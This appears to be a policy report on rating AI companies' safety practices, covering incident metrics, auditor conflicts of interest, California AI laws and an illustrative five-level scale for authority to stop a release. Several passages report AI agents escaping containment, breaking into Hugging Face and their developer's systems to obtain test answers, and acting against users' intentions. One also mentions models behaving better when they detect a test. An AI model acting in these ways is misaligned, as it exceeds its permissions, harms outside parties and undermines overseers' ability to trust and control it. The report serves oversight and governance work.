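Suppose company A runs 10,000 risky tests a year and loses control of one in 5,000, while company B runs 100 and loses control of one in 500. A would average two incidents a year and B 0.2. A would have ten times as many incidents even though each of its tests is a tenth as likely to end in a loss of control. Raters would need to know how many tests each company runs to see that A's tests are safer.

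Exposure clearly mattered at OpenAI, which says that an unusually capable internal research model drove most of the incident. But that doesn't excuse OpenAI, because it chose to run the model with reduced safeguards. OpenAI expects many other developers' models to reach comparable capabilities soon. If exposure is the main cause, companies with lower grades should begin to have similar incidents as their models catch up.

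#### Do they detect and disclose more?

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. Of the 24 that METR found in public sources, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards (the documents it publishes about new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. None of the 24 came from a publication by Google, Meta, Mistral or DeepSeek. A ranking based on this list would put Anthropic last, mainly because Anthropic publishes more.

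Disclosure explains the Hugging Face case less well. Hugging Face announced the break-in three days before OpenAI's alert, so the public would have learned of it even if OpenAI had had no monitoring, though it might not have learned whose agents were responsible.

Each of the three explanations probably accounts for part of the pattern. For OpenAI, the public record best supports a combination of high exposure and a weakness in containment that the index had no criterion for. Across the industry, companies differ so much in what they disclose that nobody can say whether those at the bottom of the index had fewer such incidents or only fewer that became public.

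### What raters could check instead

#### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are far more common than disasters, and they can reveal failing controls before a disaster happens. No agent in METR's 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

That conclusion offers only limited reassurance, because an agent that erased the evidence would probably not be on the list. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not notice or report. It also used Claude Opus 4.7 to score severity, even though seven of the cases come from that model's own system card.

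A second search can give a rough idea of how much a company overlooks. Suppose the company finds 20 incidents in its logs, and outsiders search the same logs independently and find 10, eight of which the company also found. The company seems to catch about 80% of incidents, which implies a total of 25. The real total is probably higher, since both searches will miss the best-hidden incidents.

Near misses can also be poor evidence of how well a company would handle other kinds of risk. OpenAI's agents were trying to get the answers to a test. A company could stop all such cheating and still be unprepared for criminals who misuse its model.

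#### Time to detect and report

How quickly a company notices a failure shows whether its monitoring works, and how quickly it tells others shows whether they can protect themselves. Both times depend on which event they are measured from. OpenAI's alert came 54 days after an agent first reached the internet without permission, but eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began. OpenAI then went public within two days. If a team's noticing something in late May counts as detection, detection took less than a week instead of 54 days, although the agents carried on for almost two months. Raters should therefore also measure the time until the company stops the activity.

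Average detection time can make poor monitoring look good, because it includes only the incidents a company finds. A company that finds half of its incidents within a day and never finds the rest can look better than one that finds every incident within ten days. Raters could solve this by planting incidents. With the company's permission, an outside team would stage 20 harmless violations at times the monitoring staff don't know, then record how many the staff find and how fast.

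#### Safeguard tests by outsiders

Testers can attack a safeguard as often as they like, so they don't have to wait decades for data. By the same calculation as before, 299 failed attempts in a row would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such attempts succeed. That result would hold only for similar attempts on the same system. A perfect result for the filters on OpenAI's public products would have provided no evidence about an internal model running with reduced safeguards.

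Companies can also narrow what outsiders examine. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use inside information. For the Hugging Face incident, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7–13 July. That period leaves out the warning signs in May and the days after 13 July, when agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to the opening of their report in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their 91-page report is good evidence of how the agents behaved that week, but much weaker evidence of how well OpenAI manages risk.

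#### Forecasts registered in advance

The AI Safety Index made no prediction about July, so its supporters and critics can both claim that events proved them right. A rater could avoid this by publishing probabilities with each edition, such as the chance that a company's agents will break into an outside system within a year.

The Brier score is a common way to score such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If the event happens, a rater who gave it a 20% chance scores 0.64, and a rater who gave it a 70% chance scores 0.09.

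The most useful comparison would set forecasts based only on how capable each company's models are against forecasts that also use the companies' grades. If adding the grades doesn't make the forecasts more accurate, the comparison provides no evidence that the rating measures how well companies handle risk.

Nine companies produce few results a year, and those results are likely to be related, so a rater would need several years of forecasts. The forecasts also have to be about fairly common events, and skill at predicting those may not extend to catastrophes. If companies control what becomes public, a forecaster can score well by predicting which companies will disclose problems.

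### How to avoid punishing honest reports

Suppose company A has ten incidents in a year, finds nine and publishes all nine. Company B has 40, finds eight and publishes four. A rater who marks companies down for each published incident would give B the better grade. A's managers could then improve its grade the next year by publishing fewer incidents or looking less hard for them. The same rater would mark down METR for revealing in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems.

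American aviation faced this problem in the 1970s, when pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could punish them. Since 1976 they have been able to report to NASA instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA does not use the reports for enforcement. If it learns of an unintentional violation another way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can generally avoid a fine or a suspended licence. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

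NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is good at revealing hazards, but NASA warns that because the reports are voluntary, their number does not show how often something happens. Raters should likewise use AI companies' reports to identify hazards, not to estimate how common they are.

Anonymity is harder to provide for AI companies because there are so few of them. Two of METR's 44 cases came anonymously from participants in its pilot assessment of early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) names those participants as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so readers can narrow each case down to four companies. Staff at a rival might recognise a distinctive incident.

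If the reports stay anonymous, a rater cannot use their contents to grade a company. The rater could still give credit for taking part, once the body that receives the reports confirms that the company regularly sends detailed ones. A company should lose points for failing to fix a problem it has already reported, or if outsiders discover an incident that its own monitoring should have caught, but not for the number of reports it sends.

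Incidents that harm outsiders call for different treatment, as accidents do in aviation, where the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates them and decides for itself what to examine. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* praised the investigators but criticised OpenAI's restrictions, and wanted companies to give outside investigators the kind of access the Board has. The commenter suggested that, if companies will not do so voluntarily, the law should require it for any incident above a fixed level of severity.

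## Who could set a standard that everyone accepts?

Raters can fix many of these problems alone, but they need a common definition of an incident and risk tolerance, both written by someone whom the companies and their critics trust.

This is a rough comparison of the candidates:

| Candidate | Independence | Access | Expertise | Speed | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy groups | Free of the companies, but with policy goals | Mostly public material | Good if they recruit outside experts | Months | Reputation only |
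| Academics | Depends on who funds them | Mostly public material | Strong on methods | Months to years | Reputation only |
| Industry bodies | Weak, since the rated companies are members | Very good | Strong | Fast if members agree | Over members only |
| Formal standards organisations | Mixed, since companies sit on committees | Little | Broad, but thinner on frontier AI | Years | Strong once laws or contracts cite them |
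| Private auditors | Depends on who hires them | Deep, if the company agrees | Strong but scarce | Weeks to months | Whatever the contract gives them |
| Governments | Free of the companies' fees, but not of politics | Can make it compulsory | Often thinner than the companies' | Usually slow | Can compel |

A rater can't easily have both access to a company and independence from it. METR learned much more about Anthropic than the Future of Life Institute could, but only because Anthropic gave METR's researchers access. The institute can publish a grade without anyone's permission, but it has to work mainly from public documents.

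A government can avoid this trade-off by making access compulsory. In California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom asked officials to study whether large developers should have to host independent verifiers in their labs. Verifiers who spend years beside a company's staff may start to adopt the company's views. Rotating them would help, though each new team would have to learn the company's systems.

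Governments have a credibility problem too. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* contrasts California's new laws with the self-regulation that AI executives endorsed in Washington the same month. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Newsom, who is widely expected to run for president, presented his proposals as filling a gap left by Washington. People who distrust either side may reject its standard regardless of its content.

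### Raters with interests of their own

SaferAI helped G42 write its safety framework and then ranked that framework third of twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role in two footnotes, one of them beside the overall results. They also published the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so a sceptic can check each of G42's scores. They don't mention, in describing how they graded the frameworks, whether the people who had advised G42 were kept from assessing it.

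The scores show no obvious favouritism. For example, SaferAI gave G42 only half of Microsoft's score for internal audit. G42's rank comes mostly from its governance score, which was 38% against a median of 20%. If it had scored the median for governance, its total would have been about 20% instead of 24%, and it would have come fifth.

Even if the grading is honest, a company whose adviser wrote the grading criteria knows what to put in its document, so G42's score may exaggerate how well it compares with companies that had no such help. SaferAI could ask an outside team to grade G42 without seeing the existing scores, or publish G42's score without a rank. California's new law AB 1405 forbids AI auditors from evaluating their own earlier work. It doesn't appear to cover ratings like SaferAI's, but raters could adopt the same rule voluntarily.

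The Future of Life Institute has a conflict of interest over policy. It campaigns for stricter regulation of AI and organised the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Its index gives companies credit for endorsing that statement, for how they engage with AI safety legislation, and for answering the institute's own survey. If a reviewer weighted the ten Information Sharing criteria equally, these three would make up 5% of the total score. Going from an F to an A on all three would then add 0.2 points to a company's score. Five of the eight gaps between neighbouring companies in the ranking are larger than that.

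Support for regulation may be evidence of how a company will behave, especially if the regulation would cost it money. But someone who thinks a ban on superintelligence is a mistake has no reason to treat a company's refusal to endorse one as poor risk management. The institute could publish each company's total with and without the three criteria.

The Future of Life Institute's main safeguard is its panel of outside reviewers, whom it says it chose for their expertise and absence of conflicts of interest. It also publishes the evidence they received. The panel limits the institute's influence over the grades, but the institute's staff still choose the criteria and collect the evidence. Some reviewers also have public positions on policy. Sneha Revanur, for example, leads Encode, which advocates AI regulation. The institute accepts that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgement. Adding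 a qualified reviewer who is sceptical of regulation would make the grades harder to dismiss as campaigning.

### When the rated company pays

Auditors often have a more familiar conflict of interest, because the company they examine hires and pays them. The best evidence of how this affects audits comes from other industries.

Credit rating agencies once made their money by selling reports to investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of roughly 800 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors still paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's ratings of the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

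When S&P changed how it was paid in 1974, its ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, meaning those with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. Something else might have changed at S&P that year, but this pattern is hard to explain without the change in payment. The study shows that ratings became more generous, but not necessarily less accurate, since S&P could have been too strict before.

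A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a remedy. Factories there had to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group carried on choosing and paying its own auditors. For the other, the researchers and the state regulator changed several things:

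- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke). The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

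The experiment tested all these changes together, so it can't show how much the payment reform would have achieved without the repeat checks. It also relied on measurements that a second technician could repeat. Repeating a test of an AI company's misuse filter is similarly easy, but no instrument measures whether the company's board takes risk seriously.

AI auditors have few potential clients and each contract is large, as was true for bond raters in the cases where ratings rose most. California's SB 813, which sets up a system for recognising expert AI auditors, lets them accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but not on terms that link payment to the result, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

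This rule bans the most obvious conflict of interest, but an auditor can still worry about losing the next contract. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from Larkmoor, the invented company from earlier, and a harsh report would lower the chance of renewal from 90% to 50%. The harsh report would cost the auditor $80,000 in expected profit the following year, even though its current fee is fixed.

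A company can also put pressure on auditors it doesn't pay, by withholding access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", as CalMatters reports.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial relationships and use standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. AB 1405 has a narrower rule that bars auditors from assigning people to audit subjects they were responsible for at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

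An expert group that advised Newsom went further in November 2026 and suggested that California consider assigning auditors itself. This would remove much of the pressure to please the client, as in Gujarat. Purely random assignment could send a biosecurity specialist to examine a company's defences against hackers, so the state would do better to choose at random among auditors qualified for the job.

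### What current rules require

The EU and several American states now regulate how frontier AI companies manage risk, but much of the standard is still missing:

| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves open | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria | Each company decides what level of risk is acceptable | In effect, as a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU AI Act |
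| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a framework and report critical safety incidents | How good the framework must be | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers publish safety policies and report serious incidents | How good the policies must be | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 813 | The state designates independent verification organisations | Which tests they should use | Signed; designation criteria due by 1 May 2027 |
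| California's AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law must register and be independent | Whether a company needs an audit at all | Signed; registry due by 1 December 2027, with registration compulsory from 2029 |
| White House accord | Six companies pledge internal controls and external audits | What happens if a company breaks its pledge | Signed in September 2026; voluntary |

The Future of Life Institute also counts Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws relevant to its criteria. It gives reviewers all these laws as background, not as a pass mark.

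SB 53 defines a danger without limiting how much of it a company may accept. It covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But it sets no maximum probability, so a company that accepts a 0.01% yearly chance of such an incident and one that accepts a 5% chance could both publish frameworks that comply. The EU Code goes further by requiring signatories to justify their criteria for acceptable risk, but they still choose the criteria.

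The two newest California laws regulate AI auditors but don't require any company to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their reports for at least ten years. Each report must describe the audit's limits and state whether the company followed its internal safety standards.

SB 813 became weaker as it went through the legislature. In an early version, a company could defend itself against a lawsuit by showing that a recognised body had certified its model. Legislators later reduced this to a presumption that the company had taken reasonable care, which the other side could rebut. In the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Legislators also dropped a plan for the state to write minimum standards.

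Under SB 813, an organisation that wants to become a recognised verifier proposes its own metrics and methods. If the state approves several sets, two verifiers could reach different conclusions about the same company, for the same reasons that SaferAI and AI Lab Watch do. The bill does require working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. Competitors are good at spotting each other's loopholes, but they all benefit if the standard is easy to meet.

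The White House accord is weaker still, because no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

California may soon fill some of these gaps. Under the November recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports. Licensed verifiers would turn those standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

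None of this was law by late November. Saxena reported on 26 November, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation, which he wanted passed before he left office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January if legislators miss that deadline, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

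### Formal standards

A standard from ISO, the international standards organisation, is more likely than a Californian law to be accepted in both the United States and China, because national bodies from both countries take part in ISO. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, says the joint ISO committee on AI has already published more than 20 standards.

The most relevant existing standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which sets out how an organisation should manage AI. A company can get a certificate for following it, and a companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue certificates. But ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for management systems. It doesn't set a tolerance for catastrophic risk or specify how well a frontier model's safeguards must work. The environmental standard ISO 14001 also covers management systems, and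 its certificates revealed little about how much a factory polluted.

European standards bodies are writing more detailed technical standards to support the EU AI Act. Their current work mainly covers "high-risk" uses such as hiring and medical devices, not catastrophic risks from frontier models. The European Commission asked for these standards by April 2025, but the bodies missed the deadline, and the EU has since postponed the legal duties that depend on them. For frontier models, the Code of Practice serves in place of a formal European standard until one exists.

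### Who checks the auditors?

American accountants largely policed themselves until scandals at companies such as Enron led Congress to create the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. The Board inspects audit firms and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a non-profit with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards. They also suggest that funders pay for public assessments of audit quality.

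California has the beginnings of such a system. SB 813 requires the state to have procedures for suspending or removing verifiers who misrepresent their work, have conflicts of interest or fail to follow appropriate standards. AB 1405 lets officials investigate auditors and remove them from the registry. These powers will do little good unless officials also repeat some of the audits, as repeat measurements revealed the false reports in Gujarat and a lenient audit can look as good on paper as a strict one.

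The work could also be split among several bodies, as it is in US financial reporting. There, a private non-profit writes the accounting rules, private firms audit companies, the Board inspects those firms, and a government agency oversees the whole system. For AI, legislators could set the risk tolerance, because it is a decision about how much risk the public should have to bear. A standards organisation could define terms and methods, and auditors could apply them inside companies.

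Advocacy groups and academics should stay outside this system. They can criticise a standard that both the companies and the government find convenient more freely if they didn't help negotiate it.

### Settle a standard now, or wait?

The Business Software Alliance opposed SB 813 in August 2026 because it thought the law came too early. Its members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere, which would benefit from lighter rules, but its argument deserves an answer. Methods for auditing AI are still developing and vary with the system and the risk. If a state approves some auditors now, it may favour their methods before anyone knows whether they are the best. The alliance would prefer legislators to decide first where independent checks are necessary, and then to rely on international standards.

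A standard set early can lock in the wrong criteria. If legislators had written the AI Safety Index's Risk Assessment criteria into law in June 2026, they would have left out the containment of agents during tests, which the Hugging Face break-in exposed as a weakness the next month. By then, auditors would have trained their staff on the old criteria and companies would have built their compliance departments around them, so both would have had reasons to resist a change.

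But waiting for the methods to mature lets companies go on setting their own standards. It is also unclear when that will happen, since each generation of models may need new tests.

Some parts of a standard are closer to ready than others. In SaferAI's study, the best existing commitments add up to 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while risk analysis for frontier AI may need methods that nobody has finished developing. A standard could therefore already require internal audit, a named person with the power to stop a launch, prompt reporting of incidents, and rules on auditors' conflicts of interest. It could treat specific tests and danger thresholds as provisional.

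#### Version numbers

Each edition of a standard should have a number, and raters should state which edition they used for each grade. When the rules change, the rater should grade every company once under both editions. Suppose Larkmoor scores 62 under the first edition and 55 under the second on the same evidence, then 60 under the second a year later. Readers who saw only the 62 and the 60 would think Larkmoor had got slightly worse, but it improved by five points under the second edition.

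#### Expiry dates

ISO normally reviews its standards at least every five years, and no AI company has had a safety framework for that long. SB 813 requires the state to review its criteria "regularly" but sets no interval. A fixed expiry date would be safer for provisional tests. For example, a test of hacking skill could lapse after a year unless its supporters showed that it still distinguished dangerous models from harmless ones.

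Audit reports need expiry dates for the same reason. SB 813 requires the state to accept existing audits that meet similar requirements, where practicable, to avoid duplicate work. This saves money, but without an expiry date a company could reuse a report about a model it has since replaced.

Expiry dates could also tempt a company that dislikes a strict test to delay work on its replacement and wait for the old test to lapse. To prevent this, the company's duty to show that its risk is within the tolerance should continue after the test expires. If the hacking test lapsed before a new one was ready, Larkmoor would still have to show this for its model's cyber risk by other means.

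## What should a useful scale measure?

The problems with existing ratings suggest that each level of a scale should depend on a result that an outsider could in principle observe and that could be unfavorable to the company. Good writing alone should never earn a company more than a low level. Each rating should show who checked the evidence and when, and the requirements should get stricter as the company's exposure grows.

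### Five questions and the evidence that would answer them

| Question | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company know its risks? | Its written forecasts of what a new model can do turn out to be right | Outsiders find a serious danger that the company had not considered |
| Do its safeguards work against those risks? | Skilled outsiders with plenty of time fail to get past them | The outsiders succeed, or logs show days when a safeguard was off |
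| Can someone stop unsafe work, and do they? | A launch waits because of a bad test result | A launch goes ahead before the tests finish |
| Does the company detect and correct failures? | Its staff find a failure first, and it does not come back | Customers or victims find it first, or it happens again |
| Does all this keep pace with its systems' capabilities? | Tests and safeguards are ready before a stronger model goes into use | A model gains a new ability or tool and nobody tests it again |

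A long list of risks is easy to write, so raters should check whether a company changed its risk models soon after testers found a danger that nobody had expected. Stelling and colleagues found almost no sign of this in companies' frameworks. All twelve companies scored 10% or less for feeding red-teaming results back into their risk models.

Companies also find it easier to describe safeguards than to prove that they work. Amazon's framework has nearly three pages on security and names specific encryption standards, which helped it score 74% for protecting its models from theft. It scored only 50% for proving that these measures were sufficient, and no other company did better. For safeguards against misuse, no company scored above 25% on proof.

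Testers need to examine the whole product, because parts that are safe on their own can form an unsafe system. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model that refuses harmful requests in one chat may still enable harm in another, or when it works as an agent making many tool calls in a row.

Companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities more closely than they monitor their safeguards. In SaferAI's study, the best score for monitoring capabilities was 64%, while the best score for checking that safeguards still work was 43%, and six companies scored 10% or less for those checks. Raters should also check whether old failures have returned, because a company that finds the same gap in its filter three times in a year is good at finding problems but bad at fixing them.

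Whether a company's testing keeps pace with its models depends partly on how fast their abilities grow and how often it tests them. Suppose that the models' hacking ability doubles every four months. It can then grow about 1.7-fold between tests if the company tests every three months, and 2.8-fold if it tests every six. Naver promises to test every three months or whenever performance grows sixfold. At this speed, sixfold growth would take more than ten months, so the three-month rule would always trigger first. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for committing to a regular schedule.

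### A worked example: authority to stop a release

Companies' written policies already do fairly well on this question. Stelling and colleagues found that rules for go/no-go decisions were the strongest part of companies' decision-making, with ten of the twelve companies scoring at least 50% and six scoring 75%. Scores were lower for having a policy to halt development when safeguards fall short, and no company got more than 50%. OpenAI's promise to halt does not cover withdrawing a model that people already use, and xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

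These scores do not show whether anyone at the companies has ever stopped anything. The go/no-go rules also carry little weight, making up about 1.6% of the total (a quarter of a quarter of a quarter) on the score sheet that the Future of Life Institute published in 2025.

The five levels below are an illustration made for this report, and no rater uses them. To reach a level, a company must meet its requirements and those of every lower level.

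| Level | What the rater finds | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Not stated | No rule on who can stop a release, or a rule so vague that nobody could break it | None |
| 2. Stated | A policy gives a particular post the power to stop a release, and sets out the grounds | The dated policy |
| 3. In place | Someone holds the post, loses no pay for delaying a launch, and must approve every release before it can go ahead | Contract terms, settings in the release system, and checklists from recent releases |
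| 4. Exercised or tested | In the past year, this person stopped or delayed a release because of safety evidence, or did so in an unannounced drill | The company's dated records of the test result, the decision, and what changed before the release went ahead |
| 5. Exercised or tested, with records checked by an outsider | The same as level 4 | An auditor picks releases from a complete list, compares the records with launch logs, and interviews people who wanted to go ahead |

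"Release" here includes broad use inside the company. Ziosi and colleagues write that AI companies often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies make those decisions than about public releases.

A drill can satisfy Level 4 because a careful company may have had nothing to stop. Suppose one release in ten deserves stopping, and a company has made six releases in a year without stopping any. A company whose safety director has real authority would have such a year 53% of the time (0.9⁶), and one whose director's authority is fake would have it every time. A rater who at first thought the two equally likely should now put the chance of real authority at about 35%, so the clean record is only a weak reason for suspicion.

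In the drill, the safety director receives a realistic but invented test result shortly before a launch. The company records what she decides and how long she takes, and an engineer then tries to launch the model on a test system without her approval. NVIDIA's promise of "regular safety drills" helped it score 75% for its escalation procedures in SaferAI's study. On the scale above, NVIDIA would need a record of a drill in which it practiced stopping a release.

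The record should include what the decision-maker knew at the time, because a person with full authority to stop a test may still let it run if nobody tells them what is going wrong. For example, the OpenAI leaders who handled the outage before the Hugging Face break-in did not know that agents had been communicating through a shared system.

If a chief executive overrules the safety director without new safety evidence to support the decision, the company should drop to level 2 for a year, because its rule did not constrain the company in practice. The number of stops should not affect the level. Otherwise a company could schedule a release it never intended to make, then cancel it to raise its rating.

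#### Scoring two invented companies

Larkmoor, the invented company with the excellent framework, is at level 2, although its four pages on release decisions might score 90% on SaferAI's scale. Those pages say that the safety director can stop any launch, and they set out the grounds and a deadline for her decision. In practice, the product team can publish a model without her. Last year Larkmoor launched one of its two models three weeks before it finished the hacking tests, and the safety director learned of the launch from the press release.

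Wrenfield, also invented, has two sentences on the subject: "No model goes into use without the safety lead's written approval. She can refuse if tests show a serious risk." SaferAI might score them at 25%. Wrenfield put eight models into use last year, three of them only inside the company. Two days before one launch, testers got past the cyber filter. The safety lead delayed the launch for 19 days, over the sales director's objections, while engineers fixed the filter and the testers tried again. An outside auditor chose which releases to examine, compared the approvals with the launch logs and spoke to the sales director. Wrenfield is at level 5.

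Without the auditor, a rater would have only the two sentences and could place Wrenfield anywhere from level 2 to level 4. An outsider can judge Larkmoor's level more easily, because its early launch rules out level 3.

Wrenfield's models could be unsafe even at Level 5, because the safety lead can act only on what the tests reveal, and the tests may be poor. The other four questions therefore need separate scores.

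### Maturity models

A maturity model places an organisation on a series of levels according to how well it manages its work. Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), uses one for health and safety. *The Risk Management Maturity Model* (2019), or RM3, has 26 criteria, such as emergency planning and incident investigation. Its five levels are ad hoc, managed, standardised, predictable and excellence. ORR adapted the levels from a model for software development.

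RM3 and the stop-authority scale require similar evidence. According to Rail Technology Magazine's *how we measure railway health and safety*, ORR's inspectors talk to key people at all levels of a company and watch its safety management system in action.

But RM3's levels describe how consistent a company's management is, and ORR states that RM3 is "not an audit or compliance tool". Inspectors and companies use it to discuss what to improve. ORR links the levels to safety by arguing that a company rated "excellent" is more likely to stay above the legal minimum when its performance dips, while one rated "ad hoc" may fall short even on a normal day. This is plausible for railways, where most hazards change slowly. But an AI company's "predictable" release process could work for five models and fail on the sixth, because the sixth behaves better whenever it detects a test.

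Some recent proposals apply levels to AI agents instead of companies. *CAGE-1* (2026) uses five levels: uncontrolled, manual, defined, enforced and assured. An agent should reach one of the top two on high-risk matters before a business deploys it. Human review counts as "manual", the second-lowest level. That may be right for an agent that pays refunds, but a rater of stop authority looks for human judgement, backed by software that prevents anyone from bypassing it.

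*Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) bases its levels on the evidence an organisation can produce on demand about a specific decision. An organisation's overall level is its lowest level, so a high average cannot hide a critical gap. A company could do well by keeping flawless records of a reckless decision, so anyone rating risk management has to judge the decision as well as the records.

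*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the design proposed here. It gives each released version of an agent between zero and seven "stripes". Graders rate 40 capabilities from 0 to 3 and separately record the strength of the evidence, from documentation up to independent testing. An agent can earn two stripes through documents and code, but it must show safe behaviour in actual runs to earn a third. *AgentStripes* cites the Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating product security, as a precedent for separating a rating from the rigour of the check behind it.

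Naik and colleagues tried the scale on 30 public agents, using language models as graders and only code and documentation as evidence. Seventeen agents earned one stripe and one earned two. The other twelve got no level because the graders had not seen the files they needed. Company raters could also use an "undetermined" result, since a company whose stop authority nobody has examined differs from one that has none.

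When the graders judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, an agreement of roughly 0.8 after correcting for chance. But when the researchers changed the evidence the graders saw, only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same. Raters of companies should therefore specify the records they need for each level and require the same ones from every company. The experiment does not show that the levels are correct, and Naik and colleagues say they have not yet validated them.

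All three proposals rate a single agent or deployment, so a company could get an excellent rating for one product and still have nobody who can stop the next one. Alaga and colleagues cover this with their "empowerment" criterion, but they do not specify what evidence each grade requires.

### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument, based on evidence, that one system is safe to use in a specific setting, as the Nimrod aircraft's was supposed to be. It directly addresses whether the risk is acceptable, which is what matters most to the public, while a scale of company practices does so only indirectly. But a safety case for one model does not show how the company will handle the next, and two companies' safety cases are hard to compare if they rely on different kinds of evidence.

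Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases suit a technology that changes as fast as frontier AI. Engineers designed safety cases for mature systems, and such cases are less useful when risks are numerous or hard to model. They cannot rule out unknown risks, so they may create a false sense of safety.

A rater could still use a safety case as evidence of whether safeguards work. The company would list the assumptions behind its argument, and outsiders would try to show that one is false. Few companies are ready for this. In SaferAI's study, only Google DeepMind explicitly acknowledged that its measures against loss of control depend on assumptions, and it did not specify the assumptions behind each measure.

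### Four ways to publish the result

Suppose that a rater scores Larkmoor and Wrenfield on all five questions, with levels similar to those for stop authority. This profile shows the level, the assurance level and the date of the evidence:

| Question | Larkmoor | Wrenfield |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its risks | 4, AAL-1, May 2026 | 2, unaudited, September 2026 |
| Safeguards work | 2, AAL-1, May 2026 | 2, unaudited, September 2026 |
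| Can stop unsafe work | 2, AAL-1, May 2026 | 5, AAL-2, September 2026 |
| Detects and corrects failures | 3, unaudited, March 2025 | 2, unaudited, September 2026 |
| Keeps pace | 2, AAL-1, May 2026 | 2, unaudited, September 2026 |

The rater could also reduce the profile to something simpler:

| Form of result | Larkmoor | Wrenfield | Most useful to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single grade (average of the five levels) | 2.6 | 2.6 | The public |
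| Maturity level (lowest of the five) | 2 | 2 | Boards and safety staff |
| Pass or fail (floor of level 3 for stopping unsafe work) | Fail | Pass | Regulators and large buyers |
| Profile | As above | As above | Insurers and business customers |

A single grade is quick to read, but here it makes two very different companies look the same. It also combines a level that an auditor checked in September 2026 with one that Larkmoor claimed 18 months earlier. Too little is known about either company to support a score as precise as 2.6, and Ziosi and colleagues note that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

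A maturity level helps a board decide what to work on, since the company can rise only by fixing its weakest area. But Wrenfield gets no credit for its excellent stop authority, and it could improve three of its four weak areas and stay at level 2.

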